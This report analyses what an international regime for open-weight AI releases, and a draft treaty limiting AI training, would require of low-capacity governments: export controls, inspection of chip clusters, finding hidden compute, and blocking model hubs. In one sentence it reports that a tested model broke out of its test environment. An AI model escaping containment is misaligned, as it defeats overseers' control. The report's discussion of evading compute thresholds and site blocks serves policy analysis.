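# What an international regime for open-weight AI releases would require of developing-country governments

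## What a release regime would ask of a government without frontier laboratories

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China release some of the most capable ones, and Meta, Nvidia and the French company Mistral also develop open models. Because a capable model can help someone break into a computer network as readily as defend one, some researchers and officials want states to agree on which weights a company may publish. A release regime would set such rules internationally and require states to enforce them.

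No international regime for open-weight AI releases exists. Several proposals would create one, and each would leave work to governments that have few technical staff and no frontier laboratory (a company able to train a model near the leading edge). The amount of work depends mostly on whether the rules bind only the few states where developers publish models or every state where someone might store or run one. With no regime to observe, any estimate of the burden has to rest on one published draft agreement and on existing regimes that put comparable duties on all states.

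### Why nobody can recall a published model

A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) is a file of about two terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on an ordinary external disk. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without further contact with its developer. The weights of a closed model, by contrast, stay on servers that the developer controls. Users send requests through a web page or an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and the developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model.

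Most people get open weights from a model hub, a website that stores and distributes them to the public. The best known is Hugging Face, an American company. Moonshot uploaded the full weights of its Kimi K3 model there on 27 July 2026 (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Others can then copy the weights to their own servers. Such a copy, or a copy of the whole hub, is called a mirror.

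Downloaders can also change the model. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually with far less computation than the original training. Developers routinely use it for ordinary purposes. Singapore's national AI program, for example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cheung and Wang put the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face above 100,000. Fine-tuning changes the numbers in the model file, so an inspector who searches a server for exact copies of the original will miss the derivatives.

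A developer can delete a released model from the hub, but not the copies that others have made. Once people have modified those copies and passed them along, neither the developer nor a regulator can trace them. A regime can therefore regulate one company before publication, or everyone who might hold a copy after it.

Anyone who has the file still needs enough hardware to run it. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading a two-terabyte model takes about 25 of them. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the most advanced models at a scale that would threaten national security. This is somewhat reassuring for a regulator, but the engineer works for a company that publishes weights, and the argument covers only the largest models. Smaller ones need much less hardware, and an attacker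 can rent chips. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

### The supplier states in late 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a license. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The entry that matters most for open weights covers the core technology of large models, including the weights themselves. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a model comes under it by passing any one of three thresholds:

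- training with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetic steps, whose total measures the size of a training run);
- a size of at least two trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten on public evaluations.

These thresholds catch very different models. By 20 October, on the estimates that ChinaTalk uses, no released Chinese model had crossed the computation threshold, and the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that threshold. Four models had passed two trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The gap arises because Chinese laboratories are short of chips and often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on any given task, so a model can be very large without a correspondingly large training run. The ranking threshold is the loosest, because the draft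 names no ranking body and a model can qualify by its place on a list of overall performance, safety, training efficiency or call volume (how often users query it).

A foreign government that applied the same limits would find some much easier to check than others. Anyone with the model file can count its parameters. The exact amount of training computation is in the developer's records, so outsiders can only estimate it, and a model's rank depends on who keeps the leaderboard. However, the parameter limit is easy to game, since a laboratory can design a model with just under two trillion parameters.

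The controls have large exceptions. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an international law firm, they do not cover AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or access to a restricted model through an API or an app, but they do cover deploying a restricted model on infrastructure abroad. The commerce ministry promises automatic licenses for new open-source releases, with clearance more or less on filing; IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, carries the full statement in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). If the ministry keeps to that, companies that publish weights will in effect only have to file.

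That is uncertain. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks the practical meaning of immediate clearance remains unclear. Some Chinese legal scholars had already argued for stricter rules. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal made in May by Chen Bing of Nankai University. It would require only a filing for basic models but would subject frontier models to export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not open-source the most sensitive technology. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the October draft as Beijing making clear that it can shut off the outflow, without doing so now.

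One part of the announcement took effect at once, and since 16 October exporters have had to register with the ministry before exporting any listed technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's commentary, counts licensing model weights to foreign users among the acts that require registration. A week later, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from the state broadcaster's commentary account 玉渊谭天, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The account was arguing that China had imposed no ban, so it had good reason to choose cases that went smoothly, but its report still suggests that registration alone does not stop a release.

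The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson still described the proposal as a draft. They also reported that Tencent and Moonshot had scaled down the offensive cyber abilities of new models, and that Alibaba had released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. A commercial motive would explain Alibaba's decision about as well as the draft would. The company had also kept an earlier model, Qwen 3 Max, closed, and Cheung and Wang mention press accounts of an internal dispute in January in which managers gave more weight to API revenue than the technical team did.

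The United States has so far left open-weight models alone. In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary program in which companies submit advanced models for government review before release. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites unnamed people who said officials told leading companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the program would not cover open-weight models. The exemption was probably meant to help the country stay competitive with China, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Exempt models might still face review later if their capabilities jump, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency. These reports rest on leaks, because the White House had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework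 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

The US government would also need a new legal instrument if it changed its policy. Cheung and Wang find that it has none for controlling model weights, and even the short-lived diffusion rule of January 2025 exempted weights that a developer had already published. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that by November officials were considering a milder step, requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. They had not restricted the models.

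Neither decision gives the government of Ghana or Bangladesh anything to enforce, though its companies may be affected. Shivam expects Indian businesses that build on Chinese models to face uncertainty over future releases, and cloud companies that receive restricted weights may face compliance checks. In its draft, the Chinese ministry also promises easier terms for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. For a developing country that relies on Chinese models, joining may do more to secure access than any enforcement of its own.

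### Five places to enforce a rule

China's draft applies to the exporter, but a rule on release can apply at several other points. The developer decides whether to publish. The hub distributes the file. Internet providers carry it across borders. A host, such as a cloud company or a university data center, stores the file or supplies the chips that run it. The user may fine-tune the model as well as use it.

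A supplier-side control is a restriction that a state enforces where a company makes or publishes a model. A universal duty requires every state to enforce the rule on its own territory, whether or not it has developers, so it asks considerably more of a state without frontier laboratories.

| Place | Its duties under a supplier-side control | Its duties under a universal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | None, until a capable developer starts up or moves in | Pass a law on publication and appoint someone to apply it |
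| Hub | None, unless a hub operates from its territory | Find and close local hubs and mirrors |
| Network | None | Order providers to block listed sites, and check that they do |
| Host | Help on request, for example with stolen weights | Identify data centers, set rules for them and inspect them |
| User | None | Investigate people who download or fine-tune prohibited models |

The short list under a supplier-side control can grow because companies move. ChinaTalk cites Manus, a Chinese start-up that had relocated to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal, and the parties had to reverse it. Under the October draft, a similar sale would need an export license, and the company would remain under Chinese jurisdiction even if it moved its legal home. A low-capacity state, one that lacks the staff, laws, equipment or money to carry out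 a duty it has accepted, would benefit from having the supplier do the enforcing. But a ministry in another country would then decide what a company based in that state may sell.

The case for a universal duty starts from the fact that supplier-side control works only if every supplier state takes part. If one state with capable developers stays out, its companies can publish for the whole world, and other governments can respond only after release. That is roughly the position in late 2026, with the United States exempting open models from review and China promising to clear them on filing. But under these conditions, a universal duty would require the governments with the least capacity to keep out files that the governments with the most capacity allow companies to publish. That seems hard to justify, and it would probably not work either, since the files would keep circulating from the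 supplier states.

### Four tasks

In practice, a universal duty consists of four tasks: blocking, policing hosting and fine-tuning, reporting, and inspecting. Different parts of a government handle these tasks, and a state that can manage one may be unable to manage another.

Blocking means ordering internet providers to cut off access to a hub or a mirror. The government needs the legal power to do this, a list of addresses, and someone to update the list as new mirrors appear. A telecommunications regulator may already have the legal power, but maintaining the list is ongoing work. Blocking a whole hub also cuts off every lawful model it carries.

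Policing hosting and fine-tuning means finding out who in the country stores a prohibited model, offers it to customers or trains it further. This is the most technically demanding task, because an official would have to judge whether an unfamiliar file descends from a prohibited model, and perhaps whether the changes have made it more dangerous. Even rich states do this sort of work in small specialized offices. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, yet it depended on voluntary access from five companies and lacked permanent legal standing. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 and saw the model break out of its test environment. A government without such an office would have to rely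 on another government's list of dangerous models, and would still have to work out for itself whether a given file descends from one of them.

Reporting means telling an international body which laws the state has passed, what computing equipment it hosts and what incidents have occurred. A single report need not take much work, but the officials who can write it are likely to be the same few who handle blocking orders and company inquiries.

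Inspection means entering data centers to check what chips they contain and what those chips are doing, or admitting foreign inspectors to do so. This burden falls on countries that have the hardware, which is very unevenly spread. A 2024 count found public cloud regions (groups of data centers from which a cloud company rents out computing) in 39 countries and AI chips in 30. Construction since then has made those numbers out of date, and a count of public clouds omits private and government machines. Spending is also concentrated. The four largest US technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025 and their Chinese counterparts under $40 billion, according to figures that Cheung and Wang take from a US congressional commission. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only five percent of American computing power. He is an interested party, but his estimate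 is consistent with the spending gap.

A state without AI chips would have nothing to inspect, although it might have to declare that it has none and convince others that this is true. The duty to block, by contrast, would fall on every country with an internet connection.

### When poor enforcement matters to others

A weak link is a jurisdiction whose poor enforcement defeats a rule that others enforce. A government that falls behind on the four tasks is not always a weak link, though diplomats could easily call it one.

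The label fits best when the developer and the main hubs have withdrawn a model soon after release and only a few mirrors still offer it. A single server in any country with decent connectivity can then supply the world and undo the work of all the other countries. The label fits less well when supplier states have kept a model from publication, because a country that cannot police its servers then does little harm unless someone steals the weights and stores them there. It also fits less well when a company has published a model freely and people everywhere have copied it, since well-run states hold copies too and one more lax jurisdiction adds little.

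Running a large model, by contrast, takes chips, so the states where weak oversight could matter are those that host data centers but have few people to supervise them. This is a much smaller group than low-capacity states as a whole. If every state had the same duty, a good deal of effort would go into governments whose failures would change nothing.

The government best placed to stop an attacker may also have little incentive to do so. An attacker can run a model in one country against victims in many, as the CrowdStrike finding illustrates, so that government may have few victims of its own. It would then pay for policing that mostly protected other countries. It would have a sensible reason to assign its scarce officials to other work, and the countries that bear the harm would have a reason to press or pay it to act.

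## Inspecting data centers under a draft international agreement

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would send inspectors into data centers in every member state with a sizable group of AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the treaty to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues describe the treaty's numbers as guesses and do not think governments are ready to sign it. But its duties are specific enough to be counted, and they apply to every member, whether or not it has an AI industry.

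### Limits on training rather than release

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training, including fine-tuning, above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that exists when the treaty takes effect counts as post-training. By October 2026, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 20 times the 10^24 limit, according to estimates that ChinaTalk uses.

No article in the draft agreement forbids companies from publishing weights. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the limit by mid-2025. Many of these have open weights, so Scher and colleagues judge it infeasible to stop people from using them, though they think governments could prevent large modifications.

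Under this treaty, governments would control future open weights by preventing companies from training powerful models. Anyone in a member state could still lawfully download, store and run Kimi K3, and companies would release stronger models each year until the treaty took effect. Governments that wanted to withdraw a published model would need different rules.

Governments enforcing a release regime would need different inspections from those in the draft agreement. Under the draft, an inspector mainly has to tell whether chips are training a model or running an existing one (inference). With current methods, training passes far more data between chips than inference does, so an operator who connects the chips with slow cables can more or less prove that no large training run is under way. In a release regime, running a prohibited model would itself be a violation, so the inspector would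 have to find out which model the chips were running. Scher and colleagues do not know how hard it would be to monitor inference. They add that once a model is dangerous merely to run, controls on training are not enough and governments would need more invasive ones. The draft's inspection duties are therefore best read as the minimum a release regime would require.

### What each member would have to do

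Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy and decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body keeps the registers, proposes changes to technical limits and coordinates inspections. Other members may recommend amendments, but an amendment takes effect for all members once the Council agrees to it.

Most of the duties concern covered chip clusters, which are sets of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, or 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely own a covered cluster, but a university department or a mid-sized company might. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if a fast network links them or if they work jointly on a task.

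| Duty | Deadline or limit |
|---|---|
| Find all covered clusters, inventory them and consolidate them in declared facilities | 120 days after the treaty takes effect |
| Send a register with the location, type, number and connections of the chips | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days |
| Give notice of any planned transfer of AI chips | 14 days before the transfer |
| Report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Before the run starts |
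| Admit challenge inspectors to a suspected site | Within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year |
| Answer another member's concern about compliance | Acknowledge within 36 hours, explain within five days |
| Create or empower an agency that can punish banned research | None given |

Some of these duties take more work than they seem to. The transfer rule covers every planned move of AI chips, at home or abroad, and the owner must wait for the Technical Body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction, so a data center could not simply throw it away.

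A training report must include all the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then be at the facility in person and approve the run in writing. Scher and colleagues contradict this in their commentary on the article, where they say the same runs need a report but no approval. If approval is required, a remote university might wait weeks for the two foreign officials to arrive.

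Declared facilities would have to be within reach of inspectors, and the draft suggests a limit of 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Once a cluster is in such a facility, inspectors, cameras or instruments would continuously monitor how its owner uses the chips. If this monitoring could not establish how the chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off.

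The research agency would deal more with people than with equipment. Its staff would keep in touch with researchers who work near restricted topics, such as cheaper ways to train general-purpose models, and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Parliament would have to pass penalties heavy enough to deter violations, and laws to protect whistleblowers. In a country with a few dozen AI researchers, the agency might need only two or three people, but it would need a statute before it could begin work.

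Members must also block unapproved sales of AI chips to non-members. Customs officers would have to help enforce this, and they would face the familiar problem of traders diverting chips to other buyers.

A state with no AI chips would avoid most of the paperwork, but it would still need the research law, the agency, the whistleblower protections and a way to detect new clusters. Nuclear safeguards reduce inspection for states with little nuclear material, but the draft has no comparable category. It does allow the Technical Body to vary its checks between facilities, and the Council might use this as a basis for lighter treatment of states with few chips.

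### A hypothetical state with three clusters

In a hypothetical state, a university owns 64 H100s, a telecommunications company owns 200 and a commercial data center has 1,000. All the figures for this state's filings, visits and staff are assumptions or follow from assumptions, and they are meant only to give a rough sense of scale.

Under the consolidation plan, owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move their chips into larger monitored facilities. The university and the telecommunications company would therefore send their 264 chips to the commercial data center, if it had the space and power. They would still own the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do.

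In the first year the government would file its register by day 120 and update it by days 210 and 300. The two moves would require two notices. If the data center sent one shipment of faulty chips abroad and received one shipment of replacements each quarter, the government would file eight more notices. Four reportable training runs would bring the total to 17 filings. One competent office could handle that number, though each training report could contain a very large amount of data.

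The university could carry out four such runs or none, depending on its work. Scher and colleagues calculate training times by assuming that the chips achieve half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format. At that rate, the 64 chips would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a little under two days, the 200 chips in 14 hours and the 1,000 chips in under three hours. Most fine-tuning uses far less computation than this. Using the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), a model with 70 billion parameters would have to process about 24 billion tokens to reach the threshold. Researchers who tweak a chatbot's manner would never come near it, but a team that adapts a large model to a national language might. The commercial data center could reach 10^23 FLOP, the level at which post-training would be banned outright, in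 about 28 hours.

Site visits would take more effort than filings in the first four months. Officials would visit the three sites to count chips and accompany the two moves. If sales records also pointed to 20 other organizations that might own more than 16 chips, and officials visited each one, they would make 25 visits in 120 days, or about one every five days, before routine monitoring began.

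For permanent staff, the government might assign two people to the register and transfers, two to training reports, three to the research agency, three to sales records and suspicious sites, and two to legal questions and liaison with inspectors, for a total of 12. Keeping an official on duty at the data center day and night would take about five more, bringing the total to 17. If the three clusters had stayed where they were, covering each site around the clock would have taken 15 guards and escorts instead of five, and 27 staff in all. Consolidation would thus save a small state a good deal of labor, even though the draft requires it mainly for the inspectors' benefit.

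Cameras and power meters could reduce these numbers, perhaps to 14 in the consolidated case, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could begin physical inspections today, but such inspections are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The draft requires continuous checking, so for some years members would have to choose between resident inspectors and instruments they do not fully trust. Scher and colleagues expect reliable on-chip monitoring devices to take another two to five years to develop.

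Almost any government could afford 17 salaries, but finding six or seven engineers who can identify chips and read training code would be harder, because the telecommunications company and the data center would be trying to hire the same people.

Challenge inspections would probably add little to the total. If each inspection took three officials three days, the maximum of 20 a year would take 180 working days, less than one full-time job. The Council must also approve each inspection by consensus, and the United States and China seem unlikely to agree on 20 inspections of a country with 1,264 chips. The main burden is the 24-hour deadline, because the government would need someone with the authority to open any building in the country that quickly, including military ones.

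### Who pays

Council members fund the international body through assessed contributions, so a small state would pay nothing toward the body's regular budget, which is generous by the standards of international organizations. The draft offers hardly anything for the state's own costs. Articles XII to XV cover protective action, technical reviews, amendments and withdrawal, and none of them provides money for a member's inspectors or lawyers.

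The appendices add little. In a staged plan for reaching the full treaty, Scher and colleagues mention pooled resources, which would let countries benefit from AI without programs of their own, and shared research infrastructure. Both might help a poor country, but neither would pay its officials. Under the same plan, countries other than the United States and China would begin with voluntary declarations on standard forms, which would at least give a small ministry some practice before the deadlines applied.

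The appendix on locating chips allows governments to enlist outside help with the search but does not specify who would provide it or pay for it. It also suggests that governments compensate owners who hand over chips early, for instance by buying the chips or subsidizing electricity. At 2025 prices, buying the 264 chips owned by the university and the telecommunications company would cost the hypothetical state about $8.25 million, probably more than it would spend on its 17 officials over several years. The state could avoid the purchase if the owners accepted remote access, but they would then have less reason to come forward.

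### Finding the small clusters

The hypothetical government has the great advantage of knowing how many clusters it has, which a real government would have to find out.

Scher and colleagues argue that finding most of the world's chips is feasible because most of them are in a few very large facilities. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents uses so much power and employs so many people that its owner can hardly hide it. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. To find the rest, a government can order owners to report them, compare the reports with suppliers' sales records and interview the technicians who build data centers. But they are unsure about sites with 1,000, and say the search may become quite difficult below 100.

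Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar result by asking what an outside observer could see. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that favors international limits on AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. The table combines their description of a site's appearance with the dates by which Scher and colleagues expect clusters of each size to be registered.

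| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Visible sign | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, out of proportion to the building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | None; it fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Day 100 |
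| 16 | About 0.016 megawatts | None | Year 2 |

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single test, in which a program searched satellite images for data centers. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the test shows detection works at that size but does not show where it stops working, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The estimate also assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if they were deliberately concealed.

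Sales records can narrow the search, up to a point. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, but enough for more than 15,000 clusters of 64 chips.

None of the three clusters in the hypothetical state would be visible from a satellite. The largest might show up in electricity records, because a small country may have only one power company and few customers who draw a megawatt day and night. The university's 64 chips use about as much power as some ordinary shops, so their electricity use would not reveal them. For clusters of this size, Scher and colleagues have more confidence in compensation, undercover purchases and surveillance of the black market.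 A police force that has never investigated computer hardware would find the last two difficult, and manufacturers and distributors abroad would hold the most useful sales records. The government would depend largely on honest owners and on foreign companies willing to share their customer lists.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes shifting more of the work to the companies that make and sell chips. Manufacturers would build limits into the hardware, sellers would verify their customers, and a global registry would record where each chip went. A small state would then have much less to search for. However, the paper acknowledges that the hardware controls are not ready, and chips already sold would not have them.

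The treaty text does not account for these difficulties. Article V gives every member 120 days to register all its covered clusters, while Scher and colleagues' own timetable allows until the second year for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A state that followed the timetable exactly could be in breach of the treaty for more than a year. As an alternative, they mention successive deadlines, starting with the largest sites. This would be a great improvement for a low-capacity state and would weaken security only slightly, because 64 chips would need about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training is banned.

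The burden depends heavily on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with two other proposals: *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, in which licensing starts at 10^17 operations a second (roughly 100 H100s), and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, in which it starts at 10^18 (roughly 1,000 H100s). *A Narrow Path* would cover two of the hypothetical state's clusters, while *Keep the Future Human* would cover none, since 1,000 H100s fall just short of its threshold.

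Any such limit would probably have to come down. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. To keep pace, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after the first year and less than two after the second. They hope that the ban on research would stop the trend. If it did not, the head of the Technical Body could lower the threshold immediately for 30 days in an emergency, and the Council could then make the change permanent. A ministry that had just finished counting its clusters might then have to repeat the count, with several times as many clusters to include.

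### A threshold that measures speed

Running a model takes much less hardware than training one, and memory is usually the first obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes (2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes).

Eighteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the file. Because that is more than 16, the owner would have to declare the cluster. Nvidia's H200 has about the same arithmetic speed but 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s can hold the same file. They count as only ten H100-equivalents, so the owner would not have to declare them.

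Ten chips are the bare minimum, because they would have only ten gigabytes left for the text that the model is processing, and an operator with many users would need more. Manufacturers commonly sell these chips in servers of eight, and two such servers give an operator 16 H200s with almost 2.3 terabytes of memory. The draft covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so it would not cover this one, which is exactly at the limit.

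The result depends on how much the model is compressed, and compression can somewhat reduce the model's accuracy. At 8 bits per parameter, the file doubles to 2.8 terabytes, and the operator would need 35 H100s or 20 H200s. The treaty would cover either set of chips.

Scher and colleagues chose speed because they consider it more important to training than memory, though they recognize that memory also plays a part. That seems right for a treaty about training, because speed determines how long a forbidden run would take. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. In a release regime, however, the same limit would let someone run one of the most capable open models on two unregistered servers.

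Negotiators could lower the limit to eight H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision. That would cover the ten H200s, but it would also add many small sites to the registers, and sites of that size are the hardest for governments to find. A limit on total memory would be more precise, since a threshold of one terabyte would cover both the 18 H100s and the ten H200s. But it would not address smaller models. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits easily on a single H100.

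Data-center inspection could therefore help enforce a release regime only for the largest models, and only if the rules counted memory as well as speed. A low-capacity state would have to staff an inspection office and would still have no way to stop people from using most open-weight models.

### Penalties for members and denial for outsiders

When the Executive Council finds that a member has violated the treaty, it can require more monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. Except in emergencies, states should first try milder steps, including trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. Any use of force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

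The draft agreement treats a government that fails to find a cluster the same as one that hides it. Under Article II, unauthorized training above the limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. If the hypothetical government overlooked the university's 64 chips, and researchers there used them to post-train an existing model for 19 days, they would pass the limit of 10^23 FLOP. Under the agreement, the country would then be hosting an attempt to build superintelligence.

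A demand for the chips or a round of visa bans would be a more plausible response. Bombing a university over this is hard to imagine, and the requirement of proportion would weigh strongly against it. The Council could also limit its response to extra monitoring, and a sensible Council probably would. But the draft leaves the choice to the Council, and a small state would have no vote.

A small state would also have little recourse if a powerful member acted against it first. Article XII lets any member with credible evidence take protective action, which the Council reviews afterward. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Other members agree not to retaliate for an action that meets the treaty's conditions.

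A member that could not accept these terms could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to send its covered clusters abroad to a Council-approved location or permanently disable them. The hypothetical state would lose all 1,264 of its chips, and other states could still take protective action against it as a non-member.

Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to states that do not join, except in unusual cases. Sales of other advanced chips to non-members would need approval. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better as advanced, which would include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent AI chips in member states through the cloud, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this, along with access to AI models over the internet.

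A poor country without a data center might not suffer much at first from losing access to AI chips, but it would suffer from uncertainty over the supply of phones and laptops. A government that doubted it could meet the 120-day deadline would probably join anyway, because the restrictions on non-members apply from the start and the Council can overlook a missed deadline.

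## Blocking a model hub, judged by Brazil's block on X and China's block on Hugging Face

A release regime could require even a country without AI chips to stop its people from downloading model weights from foreign websites. A state that prohibits open weights while others allow them has to restrict the sites that carry them, according to NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Governments have much more experience blocking websites than counting chips. In 2024 Brazil blocked the social network X, using a regulator and courts similar to those in many developing countries. China has blocked the model hub Hugging Face since 2023.

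### Names, addresses and traffic

When someone types a website's name, a name server, usually the internet provider's own, looks up the site's IP address, the numerical address computers use to reach it. Most blocks in Brazil work at this step, according to *Guia sobre Bloqueio de Sites, Aplicativos e Conteúdos na Internet*, a guide for judges and police from the telecommunications regulator, Anatel. The provider's name server stops giving out the correct address, and the browser shows an error. Users can get around this with a different name server or a virtual private network (VPN), which carries their traffic through a server elsewhere, often abroad, though Anatel thinks the average user will not bother.

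A provider can also refuse to carry traffic to a site's IP address. This stops people who have switched name servers, but one address may serve hundreds of unrelated sites, and the owner of the blocked site can quickly move to another address. In January 2021, Hong Kong police ordered providers to block a site that published officers' personal details. Hong Kong Free Press reported in *In a first under security law, Hong Kong police order telecoms firms* (2021) that other sites at the same address also went down, and that at least one provider had not blocked anything.

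The most demanding method is to inspect traffic as it passes. A browser usually sends the name of the site in readable form before encryption begins, so equipment on the network can detect the name and cut the connection. OONI's *Tanzania blocked Twitter/X*, which draws on the project's internet censorship tests, found signs of this method on several Tanzanian networks in August 2024, so a fairly poor country can evidently obtain the equipment.

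| Method | What the provider needs | Legal power | What else it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | Its existing name servers and a list of names | An order from a court or regulator | Every lawful page on the site |
| By address | Its existing routers and an up-to-date list of addresses | The same | Unrelated sites at the same address |
| By inspecting traffic | Inspection equipment on its network | A law that lets it examine customers' traffic | Every lawful page on the site |

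Brazil's internet law forbids providers to examine the content of traffic, so they cannot legally use the last method. None of the three methods would let a provider block one model without blocking all of Hugging Face, because once the connection is encrypted, the provider can see which site a customer is visiting but not which file the customer is downloading.

### Brazil's block on X

Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X to block certain accounts, and the company refused. On 17 August 2024 X announced that it would close its Brazilian office. Justice Alexandre de Moraes gave the company and its owner, Elon Musk, 24 hours to name a legal representative in the country. On the evening of 29 August the court's clerks recorded that nobody had replied.

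The next day Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil until it obeyed the court's orders, paid its fines and named a representative. Moraes (2024) told the president of Anatel to take all necessary steps immediately and report back within 24 hours. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, which Fortune (2024) converted to $8,900, for any person or company that used a VPN or similar means to stay on X. At first he also gave Apple and Google five days to remove X and several VPN programs from their app stores, but he suspended that part of the order within hours to spare other companies possibly unnecessary trouble.

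A panel of the court upheld the rest unanimously. However, Justice Luiz Fux objected to fining people who had taken no part in the case, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Primeira Turma do STF tem unanimidade para suspensão do X no Brasil* (2024).

Anatel runs no networks, so it cannot block a site itself. It had to pass the order to more than 20,000 telecommunications companies, answer their technical questions and check that they had complied. Each company then changed its own equipment. Global Voices' *What you need to know about the X (formerly Twitter) situation* (2024) reports that some people could still use X for most of 31 August, depending on their provider, but that it was down by 1 September. Yachmeneva examined more than 25 networks in *Brazil blocked Twitter/X* and found that some providers were blocking X by IP address and others by domain name.

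One provider, Musk's satellite internet company Starlink, told Anatel that it would not comply. The court had already frozen Starlink's Brazilian assets to cover X's fines, and on 3 September the company agreed to comply. AdGuard VPN's *Brazil bans X and targets VPN users* quotes its statement.

On 18 September X became reachable again for many users after it switched from one content delivery network to another, Cloudflare, which carries many customers' traffic through shared addresses. Providers that blocked only X's old addresses no longer blocked the site, as CCStartup's *Musk dodged Brazil's X ban by coincidence, says Cloudflare CEO* (2024) explains. Providers that blocked X by name presumably still kept it out, which would explain why only some users regained access.

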